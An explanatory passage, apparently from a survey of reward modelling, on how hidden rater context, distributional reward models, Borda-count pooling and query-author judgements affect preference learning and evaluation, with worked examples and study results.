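A developer can also give the judge a description of a person, as *From Feelings to Metrics* does in its study of "vibe-testing". In vibe-testing, people try models on their own tasks and judge the replies by their own standards. Of the 51 people who answered the paper's survey, most of them technical users, 82% had vibe-tested models.

The researchers turned the practice into a procedure for comparing answers to programming tasks. A language model expands a short description, such as "I'm a novice Python student", into a profile of what the person would ask and what she values in a reply. An LLM judge then compares two answers from her point of view on qualities such as clarity and mental effort, weighting each from 1 to 5 by its importance to her. If only one answer contains working code, that answer wins regardless of style. The main experiments used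 four descriptions, from a beginner to an advanced developer, and the model whose answers the judge preferred sometimes changed with the description.

Six graduate students judged some of the same comparisons, using the same descriptions of the user. On the original programming tasks, they agreed with the LLM judges 89% of the time. The researchers had selected shorter comparisons on which at least two LLM judges agreed, which probably raised the agreement rate. The students were guessing what a beginner would want, so the result shows that people and models interpret a description similarly, but not that beginners would agree with either.

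### Reward models that take context as an input

Stated context is of little use in training if the reward model never receives it. Pitis and colleagues trained a reward model that takes the request, the context and the answer as input and scores the answer for that context. The plain cat answer can therefore score higher for a teenager than for a physics student, even though both typed the same words.

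If the context is unknown, a model of this kind can average the scores over the possible contexts, weighted by how likely each one is. Its scores for a particular user can be wrong, and so can its estimate of who is probably asking. Pitis and colleagues proved that the total error is at most the sum of these two errors.

Suppose beginners rate the plain cat answer 6 points above the technical one, physics students rate it 4 points below, and 80% of the people asking are beginners. The true average gap is 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 4, or 4 points. Now suppose a reward model estimates the beginners' gap at 5 points and the students' gap correctly, but weights them as if only 60% of users were beginners. Its estimate of the average gap is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 4, or 1.4 points, which is 2.6 points too low. Of that error, 0.8 points come from underestimating the beginners' gap and 1.8 from using the wrong mix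 of users. Including who is asking in the model's input would remove the 1.8-point error.

A more detailed context makes the user's preference easier to predict but is harder to guess. At the extreme, a context could state which answer the user prefers. Predicting the preference would then be trivial, but guessing the context would be as hard as writing the ideal answer.

To find out whether models can use context, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which the better response depends on the context. A model that doesn't see the context can do no better than chance on them. In one example, a student wants a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. An essay on nutrition and history is better if she is taking a nutrition class, and one on sales and supply chains is better if she is entering a business competition.

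The researchers trained a reward model with seven billion parameters on such examples and some ordinary preference data. They then tested it on new requests:

| Model | Accuracy with a one-sentence criterion | Accuracy with a described scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reward model | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| Same model after training on context | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% |

The trained model had an advantage because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the test examples in the same way as the training examples. On a test that other researchers built, the trained model improved less, from 67.9% to 78.7%.

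Existing models sometimes ignored the context completely. Pitis and colleagues added an instruction saying they were looking for bad examples, so poor responses should be rated higher. A model that followed it would have disagreed with most of the original human choices on requests from Chatbot Arena. UltraRM, an existing reward model, still agreed with 72% of them, and GPT-4 Turbo with 39%. The new model, trained on context, agreed with 52%, which suggests that this training didn't fully solve the problem.

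Later studies found similar weaknesses. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) gave a small model examples of a user's past choices and told it to pay attention to which responses she had preferred, but the instruction didn't consistently improve the results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that adding a user's history directly to the input made reward models perform worse. It proposes first using a separate model to turn the history into a list of things the user cares about. A developer who simply attaches a profile to each label may therefore gain nothing.

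Models also struggle to guess the right context. When Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 guess a context from the Chatbot Arena request and the two answers, their reward model's accuracy rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 could also see which answer the person had chosen, accuracy rose to 90.9%. That figure is inflated because a context written with knowledge of the choice can reveal that choice.

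A user's earlier choices are a fairer source of context. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose answers as each user would. With no information about the user, their reward model matched 53% of these choices. With a profile inferred from two earlier choices it matched 64%, and with 32 choices it matched 76%, close to the 80% it achieved with the real profile. For one of the five users, though, 32 choices raised accuracy only from 53% to about 61%. Real people are less consistent than these simulated users, so the model may need more examples of their choices.

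### Keeping the spread of judgements

Often nobody recorded the context and it is too late to ask, but a developer can still train a reward model to predict how widely judgements of an answer vary. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proposed two versions of this, which replace the single score with a distribution of scores.

The mean-and-variance version gives each answer an average score μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how far scores spread around the average. If the scores follow bell curves, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is:

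P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. If A's average is 1 point higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, about 92% of raters should choose A. If the standard deviations are 1 and 3, only about 62% should. Training fits the averages and standard deviations to the recorded choices, much as it fits an ordinary reward model's scores.

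The categorical version instead assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores, so it can represent two opposed groups of raters, which a single bell curve can't. This matters because *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that disagreement in the repeated ratings of HelpSteer2 and MultiPref often forms clusters or opposite extremes, not just small variations around an average.

Siththaranjan and colleagues stress that the spread comes from hidden context, not a shortage of data. Collecting more votes on the cat answers wouldn't shrink it, because beginners and physics students would still disagree.

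They tested the idea on Anthropic's preference data, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The reward model was trained without information about which instruction applied to each comparison. Their measure, r², is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than from hidden context. With the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. A developer could therefore notice that raters were following different standards even if nobody had recorded those standards.

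Choices alone don't always determine the averages and spreads of raters' scores, because different combinations can predict the same votes. For example, a 62% preference for A could reflect a small average lead with little variation in scores or a large average lead with a lot of variation. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* addresses this by adding rough quality labels for individual answers, which help fix the scale.

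Zhang and colleagues used more of the information that raters provide by training their mean-and-variance model to match the share of raters who gave each verdict. The model predicts the difference between two answers' scores, and treats a difference of less than 0.5 as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

Suppose the predicted difference between two answers averages zero. If its standard deviation is 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of raters will declare a tie and almost none will have a significant preference. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that 45% will have a significant preference, split evenly between the two answers. An ordinary reward model would score the two answers equally in both cases, although they are equally good in the first case and suit different people in the second.

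The researchers also trained a categorical model on HelpSteer2's scores from 1 to 5. It flags an answer as contested when the product of its predicted probabilities for a 1 and a 5 is high. The product is 0.09 for an answer with a 30% chance of each score, but 0.0004 for a mediocre answer with a 2% chance of each, even if both answers average 3.

Zhang and colleagues measured how well the models identified contested pairs, meaning those on which raters significantly preferred opposite answers. They used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen contested pair as more contested than a randomly chosen uncontested one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On HelpSteer2, the categorical model scored 0.648 and the best ordinary reward model scored 0.489. On MultiPref, the mean-and-variance model scored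 0.615 and the best ordinary model scored 0.494.

The ordinary models did no better than guessing, so the improvement is meaningful. But the categorical model still ranked the wrong pair higher about 35% of the time, and it was slightly worse at predicting which answer a rater preferred (65.9%, against 67.8% for an ordinary model trained on the same votes). Its scores could help a developer choose which requests to examine, but they are too unreliable to settle whether a particular request is contested.

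A spread of scores also doesn't show why people disagree. Pitis and colleagues point out that a predicted distribution leaves the preference undecided, because it doesn't link each score to a context. According to *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), repeated judgements allow researchers to estimate whether disagreement comes from an ambiguous item, a rater's stable habits, differences between groups or a change in context. *BayesJudge* (2026) offers a statistical model that separates ambiguity from raters' errors and from the effect of which answer they saw first.

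Most datasets have too few raters for this. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) notes that three raters per item is typical, and used many more in its own study of open-ended requests. It also found that scores from reward models and LLM judges matched people's ratings less well when the difference in quality was subtle or contested.

### Judges that predict the split

LLM judges can also hide disagreement among raters. On MultiPref, Zhang and colleagues found that a standard judge named a winner about as often when raters diverged (74% of comparisons) as when they broadly agreed (73%).

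Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained judges to predict what share of people would prefer each answer. If seven of ten raters chose answer B, the judge can learn directly to reply 0.7. If only one person has rated each pair, the judge can learn through rewards. It states a probability p that B is better and receives a reward of 1 − (1 − p)² if the rater chose B and 1 − p² if the rater chose A.

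The average reward is highest when the judge states an honest estimate. Suppose 70% of people would choose B. A judge earns 0.70 on average if it states 1, 0.75 if it states 0.5, and 0.79, the maximum, if it states 0.7. The judge is never given the 70% figure, but it can learn it from patterns across many requests.

Judges that learned through rewards from one vote on each of 50,000 requests did better than judges that learned directly from the same total number of votes, ten on each of 5,000 requests. Li and colleagues credit the greater variety of requests, but the training methods also differed, so the experiment doesn't isolate that effect. Still, the result suggests that a developer may not need several raters on every pair for training, though it does need many raters on a few requests to check the predicted splits.

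The best version of Google's Gemma-2-9B had a mean squared error of 0.076, compared with 0.126 when the researchers asked the original model for its confidence. The best version's typical error was still about 28 percentage points, partly because ten votes give only a rough estimate of the true split.

A larger problem with the data is that the votes came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged each pair while playing a randomly chosen character. Li and colleagues also tested their judges on 1,000 comparisons, each labelled by three people. The Gemma judge matched the majority 73% of the time and GPT-4 66%. That test checked only whether the judge chose the more popular answer, so there is no evidence yet that it can predict how real people's votes would split.

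### When the assistant knows nothing about the user

Critics can object that labels with context don't help when an assistant has to answer a stranger. A developer can average the scores over all the possible users, but that requires knowing how common each kind is. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of research on combining preferences, notes that finding the best single way to answer a mixed group may require information that is often missing, such as who each rater was. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that ordinary reward models already combine users' preferences in a way that resembles the Borda count, a voting rule.

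Developers still need a default when each judgement is tied to a stated context, but a developer who knows how judgements vary can choose between more options than one who has only an average.

A reward model that reads context can help an assistant choose which question to ask the user, by scoring the possible replies under each answer the user might give. If the best reply about coffee depends on whether the user has hypertension but not on whether she prefers tea, the assistant should ask about hypertension.

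A predicted spread in ratings is much less useful for deciding when to ask the user a question, because a question helps only if missing information caused the disagreement. Of the 50 divisive WildBench requests that Zhang and colleagues examined, only eight were underspecified, while 21 involved disagreement over whether the assistant should comply or refuse. Asking the users what they meant might not have settled those 21 disagreements.

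The assistant can also cover several readings in one reply. Such a reply may not be anyone's favourite, but it can score reasonably well in every context. An LLM judge may already prefer such replies, so a developer who relies on one should be careful. Zhang and colleagues found that a judge gave them an average of 8.48 out of 10 and clarifying questions only 6.94. The comparison doesn't show which replies users would have found more helpful.

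Finally, the assistant can be cautious and avoid answers that some people would rate very badly. Suppose 90% of readers would rate an answer about coffee without a health warning 9 out of 10 and the other 10% would rate it 2, while everyone would rate an answer with the warning 8. The answer without the warning has the higher average, 8.3 against 8. If the developer instead compares the scores at the fifth percentile (the level that 5% of scores fall below), the answer with the warning scores higher, 8 against 2.

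Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this rule on jailbreaks, which are requests designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful reply. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful reply to the safe one on 25% of jailbreaks. The categorical model did so on 32% when it compared average scores, but on 13% when it compared scores at the first percentile. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model. The researchers tested only the reward models and didn't train an assistant with them.

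A rule that looks only at the lowest scores can also be too cautious. It lets a small minority of raters block an answer, and they may be careless raters instead of people with high blood pressure. It could also reject an excellent technical explanation because a few beginners would hate it. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore recommend that people examine the answers with the widest spreads before a developer releases the model. A reviewer who reads the low ratings for the coffee answer can see that it lacks a health warning, which they couldn't tell from the spread alone.

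## What happens when judgements made for different imagined users are pooled

An ordinary reward model receives no context, so it has to fit every judgement of the cat answers with one set of scores, whichever user each rater pictured. Developers need a default user or stated contexts only if this pooling does harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the pooled scores don't measure the average benefit to users.

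### How training counts votes

Their theorem concerns the Borda count, a voting rule that takes its name from Jean-Charles de Borda, who put it forward in the 18th century. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below it. For answers to a request, the Borda count is the average chance of beating an alternative:

Borda(A) = average, over the alternatives B, of P(A preferred to B)

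An answer's Borda count ranges from near 0 if it almost always loses to near 1 if it almost always wins. Suppose a developer has unlimited votes on every pair of answers, and the reward model can give each answer any score. By the theorem, Bradley–Terry training will then rank the answers by their Borda counts, whatever hidden context affected the votes.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Training reaches the best fit when no small change to any answer's score would reduce the total penalty. A small increase in A's score changes the penalty in proportion to the gap between how often the model predicts that A will win and how often A really wins, averaged over the alternatives. At the best fit this gap must be zero, so:

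Borda(A) = average, over the alternatives B, of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The average includes A's comparison with itself, which counts as half a win, so the same formula applies to every answer. The right-hand side depends on A only through A's score and rises with that score, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to votes with hidden context, with a small penalty on large scores that keeps them finite when raters are unanimous. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) leaves out the penalty and arrives at the same ranking.

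### Beginners and experts

Suppose an assistant can answer the cat request in three ways. The plain answer avoids technical terms, the technical one discusses the Copenhagen interpretation, and the layered one starts with a few plain sentences and then explains the physics. Of the raters, 60% picture a beginner and 40% picture an expert. Assume for now that real users divide in the same proportions, and that the answers benefit them as follows:

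| Answer | Benefit to beginners | Benefit to experts | Average benefit | Summed win rates | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5 | 1 | 3.4 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | +0.27 |
| Layered | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 | 0 |
| Technical | 0 | 5 | 2.0 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 | −0.27 |

Summing each answer's win rates against the other two gives the same order as the Borda count. The layered answer has the highest average benefit, but training gives the plain answer the highest score.

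The fitted scores illustrate the proof. They predict that the plain answer will beat the layered one 57% of the time and the technical one 63% of the time. The true rate is 60% in both cases, so both predictions are wrong, but they add up to the correct total of 120%.

The last step of training can magnify a gap as small as 0.27. In an idealised version of that step described by Halpern and colleagues, an answer's new share of the assistant's replies is proportional to its old share multiplied by exp(β × score), where β sets how strongly training favours higher-scoring answers. If the assistant first gave each answer a third of the time, a β of 1 would raise the plain answer's share to 43%. A β of 10 would raise it to 93% and leave the layered answer with 6%.

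Both the best answer and the answer that training favours depend on the mix of users, but they change at different points. If s is the share of beginners, the average benefit is 1 + 4s for the plain answer, 4 for the layered one and 5 − 5s for the technical one. Their summed win rates are 2s, 1 and 2 − 2s, respectively.

| Share of beginners | Best average benefit | Answer that training favours |
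|---|---|---|
| 10% | Technical (4.5) | Technical |
| 30% | Layered (4.0) | Technical |
| 50% | Layered (4.0) | Three-way tie |
| 60% | Layered (4.0) | Plain |
| 80% | Plain (4.2) | Plain |

The layered answer is best on average whenever beginners make up between 20% and 75% of users. Training never ranks it first, because one group ranks it above only the plain answer and the other above only the technical one, so its total score is always exactly 1. Training favours the technical answer until beginners become the majority, and then favours the plain one.

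Telling every rater to assume the user is a beginner wouldn't solve this. Every rater would prefer the plain answer to the layered one and the layered one to the technical one, so the plain answer would win whatever the real mix of users. If 60% of users are beginners, the result is the same as with pooling, but with a much larger gap between the scores. If 30% are, the beginner default is worse than pooling, because the plain answer gives users an average benefit of 2.2 and the technical one gives them 3.5.

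Raters would choose the layered answer if the guidelines told them to weigh everyone who might have sent the request, and if they knew the proportion of each kind of user and how much each answer would benefit them. If the assistant could find out who was asking, it could give beginners the plain answer and experts the technical one, and the average benefit would be 5.

### What votes leave out

Pooling goes wrong in this example because a vote records which answer a rater prefers but not by how much. Experts lose only 1 point if they get the layered answer instead of the technical one, but 4 points if they get the plain one.

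No training method can recover the missing information from the votes alone. Suppose the layered answer were worth 2 points to everyone instead of 4. Beginners and experts would both still rank it between the other answers, so every vote would be the same. But its average benefit would be 2.0, and the plain answer, at 3.4, would be the best choice. A method that uses only votes has to give the same ranking in both cases, so it will be wrong in at least one of them.

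Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this limit in general for votes that depend only on which answer a person prefers. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends it to votes that follow a continuous model of preference, in which a rater becomes gradually more likely to choose an answer as its advantage grows. With at least two answers and two kinds of user, a developer can't learn the ranking by average benefit without some information about the raters.

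Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooling ranks answers in order of average benefit if hidden context raises or lowers each answer's benefit independently, with the same pattern of variation for every answer. These conditions might roughly hold if raters differed only in mood or attention. They fail in the cat example, where the plain answer's benefit varies by 4 points, the technical answer's by 5 and the layered answer's not at all. The variations aren't independent either, since the users who gain least from the plain answer gain most from the technical one.

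In a small simulation to check the theorem, answers were numbered from 0 to 1. Answers below 0.8 were worth their own number to everyone. Answers from 0.8 upwards were worth twice their number to half the people and nothing to the other half, so the average benefit still rose steadily. The Borda count fell from about 0.9 to about 0.5 at 0.8, because half the people preferred almost any other answer. The scores from ordinary training closely followed the Borda count, not the average benefit.

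Discounting strong preferences can harm a minority. In an example from the same researchers, a company asks customers of its college admissions chatbot whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from wealthier families and would slightly prefer other content, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often. Poorer students then miss information they need to work out whether they can afford college.

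However, the researchers warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A rater who gave a harmless answer a score of minus 1,000 would dominate a simple average, but under the Borda count her ranking would carry the same weight as anyone else's.

The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 40% who favour the technical answer realise that the plain one is winning, they can claim to like the layered answer best. Its summed win rates then rise from 1.0 to 1.4, which beats the plain answer's 1.2, and the experts get an answer worth 4 to them instead of 1. In this case misreporting also raises the average benefit, but voters could use the same tactic to block an answer that suits most people. Paid raters who are guessing about a stranger have little reason to do this, but users who vote on answers to their own requests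 have more.

### How the choice of alternatives changes the winner

Halpern and colleagues write that the Borda count tends to favour compromise answers that no group strongly dislikes. The layered answer is a compromise, but it loses in the cat example because the only alternatives are the two extremes.

Suppose there is also a muddled answer worth 3 points to both groups. Everyone prefers the layered answer to the muddled one, but experts prefer the muddled one to the plain one. With 60% beginners, the summed win rates become 2.0 for the layered answer, 1.8 for the plain one, 1.2 for the technical one and 1.0 for the muddled one. Training now favours the layered answer, although nobody's opinion of the original three has changed.

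Near-copies can reverse the result again. Suppose the assistant also produces three paraphrases of the layered answer, and raters split evenly between any two of the four versions. The layered answer wins half of its contests against the paraphrases, so its total rises to 3.5. The plain answer beats each paraphrase 60% of the time, so its total rises to 3.6 and it takes the lead. Halpern and colleagues consider this a natural problem for language models, which often produce the same answer in many slightly different wordings. The number of paraphrases depends largely on how the developer samples answers, so the sampling method can also affect which answer wins.

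In practice, a reward model is usually trained on only a few votes per pair and has to generalise from similar requests, so votes on the cat request are mixed with votes on other requests for explanations. The theorem assumes unlimited votes and a separate score for each answer, so it predicts only roughly what a real model will learn.

### Confident scores on divided votes

Many developers discard the minority's votes before training and keep only the majority's choice for each pair. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. If there were many raters and 60% of them pictured beginners, every label would favour the plain answer over the layered one. The labels would be the same as if the developer had chosen to assume by default that users are beginners.

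Majority labels sometimes improve the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues constructed a case with three answers:

- Answer A is worth 10 to 60% of people and nothing to the rest.
- Answer B is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the rest.
- Answer C is worth 2 to everyone.

The average benefits are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in every pair the majority prefers the answer with the higher average, so majority labels would rank the answers correctly. But ordinary training on all the votes would put B first, because its Borda count is 0.60 and A's is 0.57.

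A reward model trained on majority labels gets no information about whether raters disagreed. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters on their datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. For each dataset, they trained one Bradley–Terry reward model on majority labels and another on every individual vote, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta.

The researchers then measured how firmly each model favoured whichever answer it scored higher. They wanted a model to be confident where raters agreed and close to 50% where raters were divided. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to its preferred answer on test pairs that it hadn't seen in training:

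| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, every vote | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, every vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rater opposed the majority's choice | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most raters declared a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Raters diverged | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Raters significantly preferred opposite answers | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

In MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels was slightly more confident on pairs where raters disagreed than on pairs where they agreed. Training on every vote lowered confidence on both groups but left them almost equal, at 66% and 67%. In HelpSteer2, confidence was only 3 or 4 points lower on pairs where raters disagreed.

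Some of this confidence is reasonable. If three of four raters choose the same answer, the model should give that answer a probability of about 75%, and if they split evenly it should give each answer 50%. An average of 66% on MultiPref's diverging pairs could therefore be close to right. But the agreed pairs, where raters were almost unanimous, got nearly the same average, so a developer couldn't tell from the scores which pairs had divided raters.

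MultiPref's test set had only 127 agreed pairs and 178 diverging ones, so differences of 1 or 2 points between those groups mean little. The models were less confident where most raters had declared a tie, so they seem to have learned when two answers are about equally good, but not when the answers suit different people. Distributional reward models, which predict a spread of scores, separated these two situations somewhat better in the same researchers' tests.

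### Can raters' guesses stand in for the real mix of users?

Pooling works reasonably well when a request has one intended reader, or when one answer is simply wrong. In those cases, raters' individual errors should cancel out, so more votes bring the estimate closer to the answer's true value. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) sets out the assumption behind this argument, that each answer has one true value and raters disagree because their biases distort it. The assumption fails in the cat example, where the plain answer is worth 5 to a beginner and 1 to an expert.

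A stronger defence accepts that users differ. If 60% of raters picture beginners and 60% of real users are beginners, the raters' votes will match the votes users would have cast. Training then favours the plain answer, which 60% of users would choose over either alternative. The layered answer would benefit users more on average, but many people would consider the majority's choice fair. The developer would also have reached it without identifying any users.

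Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues argue in *Beyond the Binary* that choices between two answers miss the broader preferences of the people an assistant is meant to serve. The cat example supports this, since even perfectly representative votes favour the wrong answer if the goal is average benefit. Still, a developer might accept that loss if pooled judgements at least reflected the votes of real users.

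The result of pooling depends on which users the raters imagine. Suppose 60% of raters imagine a beginner, but only 30% of real users are beginners. Training on the pooled judgements would then favour the plain answer, which suits beginners but which the other 70% of users would rank last. Hiring more raters from the same pool wouldn't help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of what those raters imagine.

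Raters who understand the users well may still fail to reproduce the mix of users in their votes. Suppose every rater knows that 60% of the people who send the cat request are beginners. If each rater judges for the likelier user, all of them will choose the plain answer, and the votes won't reflect the 40% who are experts. Pooling preserves the mix only if about 60% of raters picture a beginner and the rest picture an expert. This could happen if raters judged for people like themselves and the workforce resembled the users, but a workforce can easily differ from the public. InstructGPT's raters, for example, were mostly young graduates.

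A developer could test the defence by showing the same pairs of answers to raters and to the people who sent the requests. If 60% of raters prefer the plain answer, about 60% of the senders should too, and the match should hold for many kinds of request. The margin of error would be about 10 percentage points with 100 senders, which is too large to reliably distinguish a 60% majority from an even split, but only about 3 points with 1,000.

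If the votes don't match, the developer could help to explain why by asking each rater whom she had in mind and each sender how much she already knew. The developer could then reweight the votes to match the mix of senders, without collecting new judgements. If 60% of raters pictured beginners but only 30% of senders were beginners, each vote cast with a beginner in mind would count as half a vote and each vote cast with an expert in mind as 1.75 votes.

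The corrected votes would favour the technical answer, which would give these users an average benefit of 3.5, compared with 2.2 for the plain answer. The layered answer would still be better, at 4.0, but the developer would need to ask how much each answer helped to discover that. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that a model trained to predict such ratings instead of votes learns the average benefit even with hidden context. However, the ratings must come from the right mix of people, and one person's 4 out of 5 must mean roughly the same as another's.

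## Do people judge answers to their own requests better than outsiders do?

Correcting raters' votes to match the judgments of the people who sent the requests helps only if those people judge answers well. The most direct evidence on this comes from research on web search.

### Raters judging their own searches

Chouldechova and Mease (2013), in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, tested whether people judge results more accurately for their own queries. They couldn't trace the people behind the queries in Google's logs, so they started with a pool of paid raters in the United States. On seven occasions over 19 weeks, each rater could contribute one query from their own Google search history that they had typed for personal reasons. They contributed 23,530 queries in total.

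The researchers then ran six experiments, each with between 4,420 and 5,000 of these queries. Raters saw a query with two lists of ten results side by side, and chose the list they would prefer if they had typed the query, or expressed no preference. Each query went to the rater who had written it and to five others from the same pool. The screen didn't show who had written the query, so raters could recognise their own only from memory.

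In five of the experiments, the researchers designed one list to be better on average. They assumed that Google's ranking is better than any rearrangement of it, and made the worse list by altering that ranking. In one experiment they deleted the third word of the query, so the worse list for "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty" contained the results for "Chase Freedom double warranty". A rater scored 1 for choosing the better list, 0 for no preference and −1 for choosing the worse list.

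People judging answers to their own requests had a higher average score than outsiders in all five experiments. The difference was statistically significant in three, labelled deep results, swapped results and dropped word in the table. The table also shows how many raters of each kind the researchers would have needed to establish that raters preferred the better list.

| Experiment | Better list | Worse list | Authors needed | Outsiders needed | Saving |
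|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep results | Google's 1st result, then its 12th to 20th | Google's 1st result, then its 42nd to 50th | 19 | 24 | 21% |
| Swapped results | Google's top ten | The same ten, with two results from places 2–5 and two from places 6–10 exchanged | 191 | 322 | 41% |
| Two results inserted | Google's top ten | The 11th and 12th results moved up to 2nd and 3rd place | 60 | 60 | 0% |
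| One result inserted | Google's 1st result, then its 12th to 20th | The same list with the 21st result in 5th place | 1,381 | 1,545 | 11% |
| Dropped word | Google's top ten for the full query | Google's top ten for the query without its third word | 24 | 43 | 44% |

The gaps in average score were small, at between 0.003 and 0.049 on a scale from −1 to 1. A gap of 0.04 would arise if 2 raters in every 100 switched from the worse list to the better one. Such gaps can still save many raters, because the number needed depends on the square of the average score. If m is the average score and s is the standard deviation of the scores:

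Raters needed = (1.96 × s / m)²

If s is 0.9, and outsiders average 0.16 and authors 0.20, a company needs 122 outsiders or 78 authors. If the two lists are closer in quality, so that outsiders average 0.04 and authors 0.08, it needs 1,945 outsiders or 487 authors. In practice, when the lists were very similar, with only one result inserted, authors scored barely higher than outsiders, perhaps because knowing the purpose of a search doesn't help much in spotting one weak result.

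A company can partly make up for the gap by hiring more outsiders. In the swapped-results experiment, 191 authors provided as much information as 322 outsiders, so outsiders would be better value if each of their judgements cost less than about 59% as much as an author's.

Memory may explain part of query authors' advantage. In three experiments, the better list was Google's top ten, which they had probably seen when they first searched. Chouldechova and Mease designed the deep-results experiment to rule this out, so neither list contained the results that Google had ranked second to tenth. Query authors still did significantly better, but their advantage was only about half as large as in the swapped-results and dropped-word experiments.

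On the other hand, the scoring may understate the authors' advantage. The list scored as correct was better only on average, so an author with an unusual need could lose points by correctly choosing the other one. The researchers also asked raters not to contribute highly personal or confidential queries, which outsiders might have found hardest to judge. Many raters never finished their tasks, so the results cover only the 39–55% of queries that both the author and at least one outsider judged.

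The sixth experiment used a real change that Google was considering, and nobody knew which list of results was better. Outsiders reacted fairly negatively to the change, as they had in earlier tests. Data from live users were much closer to neutral, and so were the scores of people judging their own requests. If those people were right, hiring more outsiders would only have made Google more confident in the wrong conclusion. Chouldechova and Mease admit that they can't make this case convincing, because they describe neither the change nor the live data.

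### Judges who disagree but rank systems alike

Other research on search suggests that it often doesn't matter who judges when the goal is to compare search engines. Researchers make these comparisons using test collections, which are fixed sets of queries and documents, with judgements of which documents are relevant. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, Voorhees (2000) used collections from TREC, a long-running series of workshops on search, to compare the judgements of the people who wrote the search topics with those of other people. The judgements differed substantially, but the search systems ranked in nearly the same order whichever judgements were used.

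Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) repeated her method on a newer collection in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*. They report that the overlap between her judges was around 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They measured the similarity of the rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of systems in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Her result was 0.89, so about 19 of every 20 pairs stayed in the same order.

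Voorhees's outsiders had a fuller explanation of each request than raters of chat answers usually get. Each topic came with a title, a description and an account of what would count as relevant, averaging about 88 words in total. Parry and colleagues used 43 queries from Bing's logs, which averaged about eight words and came with no explanation. Neither the original judges nor the eight search researchers who judged the documents again had written the queries, so the study by Parry and colleagues compares two groups of outsiders.

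These judges agreed even less. For the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder), one researcher pictured somebody who wanted to know how the condition would affect a sibling. Another pictured a reader who already knew the medical terms and wanted only the connection between the two conditions. Agreement on this query was close to chance (kappa = 0.06).

The order of the systems still changed little, with a tau of 0.88 to 0.90, but some systems moved much more than others. The least stable were those that used large language models to rank documents or had learned from such models.

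Parry and colleagues also scored the new judges as if they were search systems, based on how well their judgements reproduced the original ones. The judges scored up to about 0.81 out of 1, and the best systems scored 0.78 to 0.80. A system that scored much higher might have learned how the original judges interpreted the queries without becoming more useful to anyone else.

Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, compared three groups of judges to separate the effect of writing a topic from the effect of expertise. The first group were task experts who had written the topics, the second were task experts who hadn't, and the third were people who had neither written the topics nor had expertise in the task. Agreement between the groups was low, and changing the judges caused small but consistent differences in the search systems' scores and rankings.

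*Relevance assessment* (Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues, 2008) has two versions of its abstract, which differ on whether non-experts can replace the other groups of judges. The version on Microsoft's website warns that they may not be able to. The version on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's website concludes that they may be able to, with some caution. Both say that judges who wrote the topics are preferable, but those judges were also experts, so this doesn't show how much authorship adds by itself.

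### When authors change their minds

People also make mistakes when judging answers to their own requests. For *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments* (2023), Sakai, Tao and colleagues wrote 50 search topics and judged about 207 documents for each. Two outsiders also judged every document. The outsiders were either part-time student workers or professional labellers at a company.

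The researchers then looked again at 218 documents that the request's author had called irrelevant but both outsiders had called relevant, with at least one calling them highly relevant. The authors changed their minds about 102 of them (46.8%). In many of their notes on the documents they now considered highly relevant, they said in effect that they didn't know how they had missed them.

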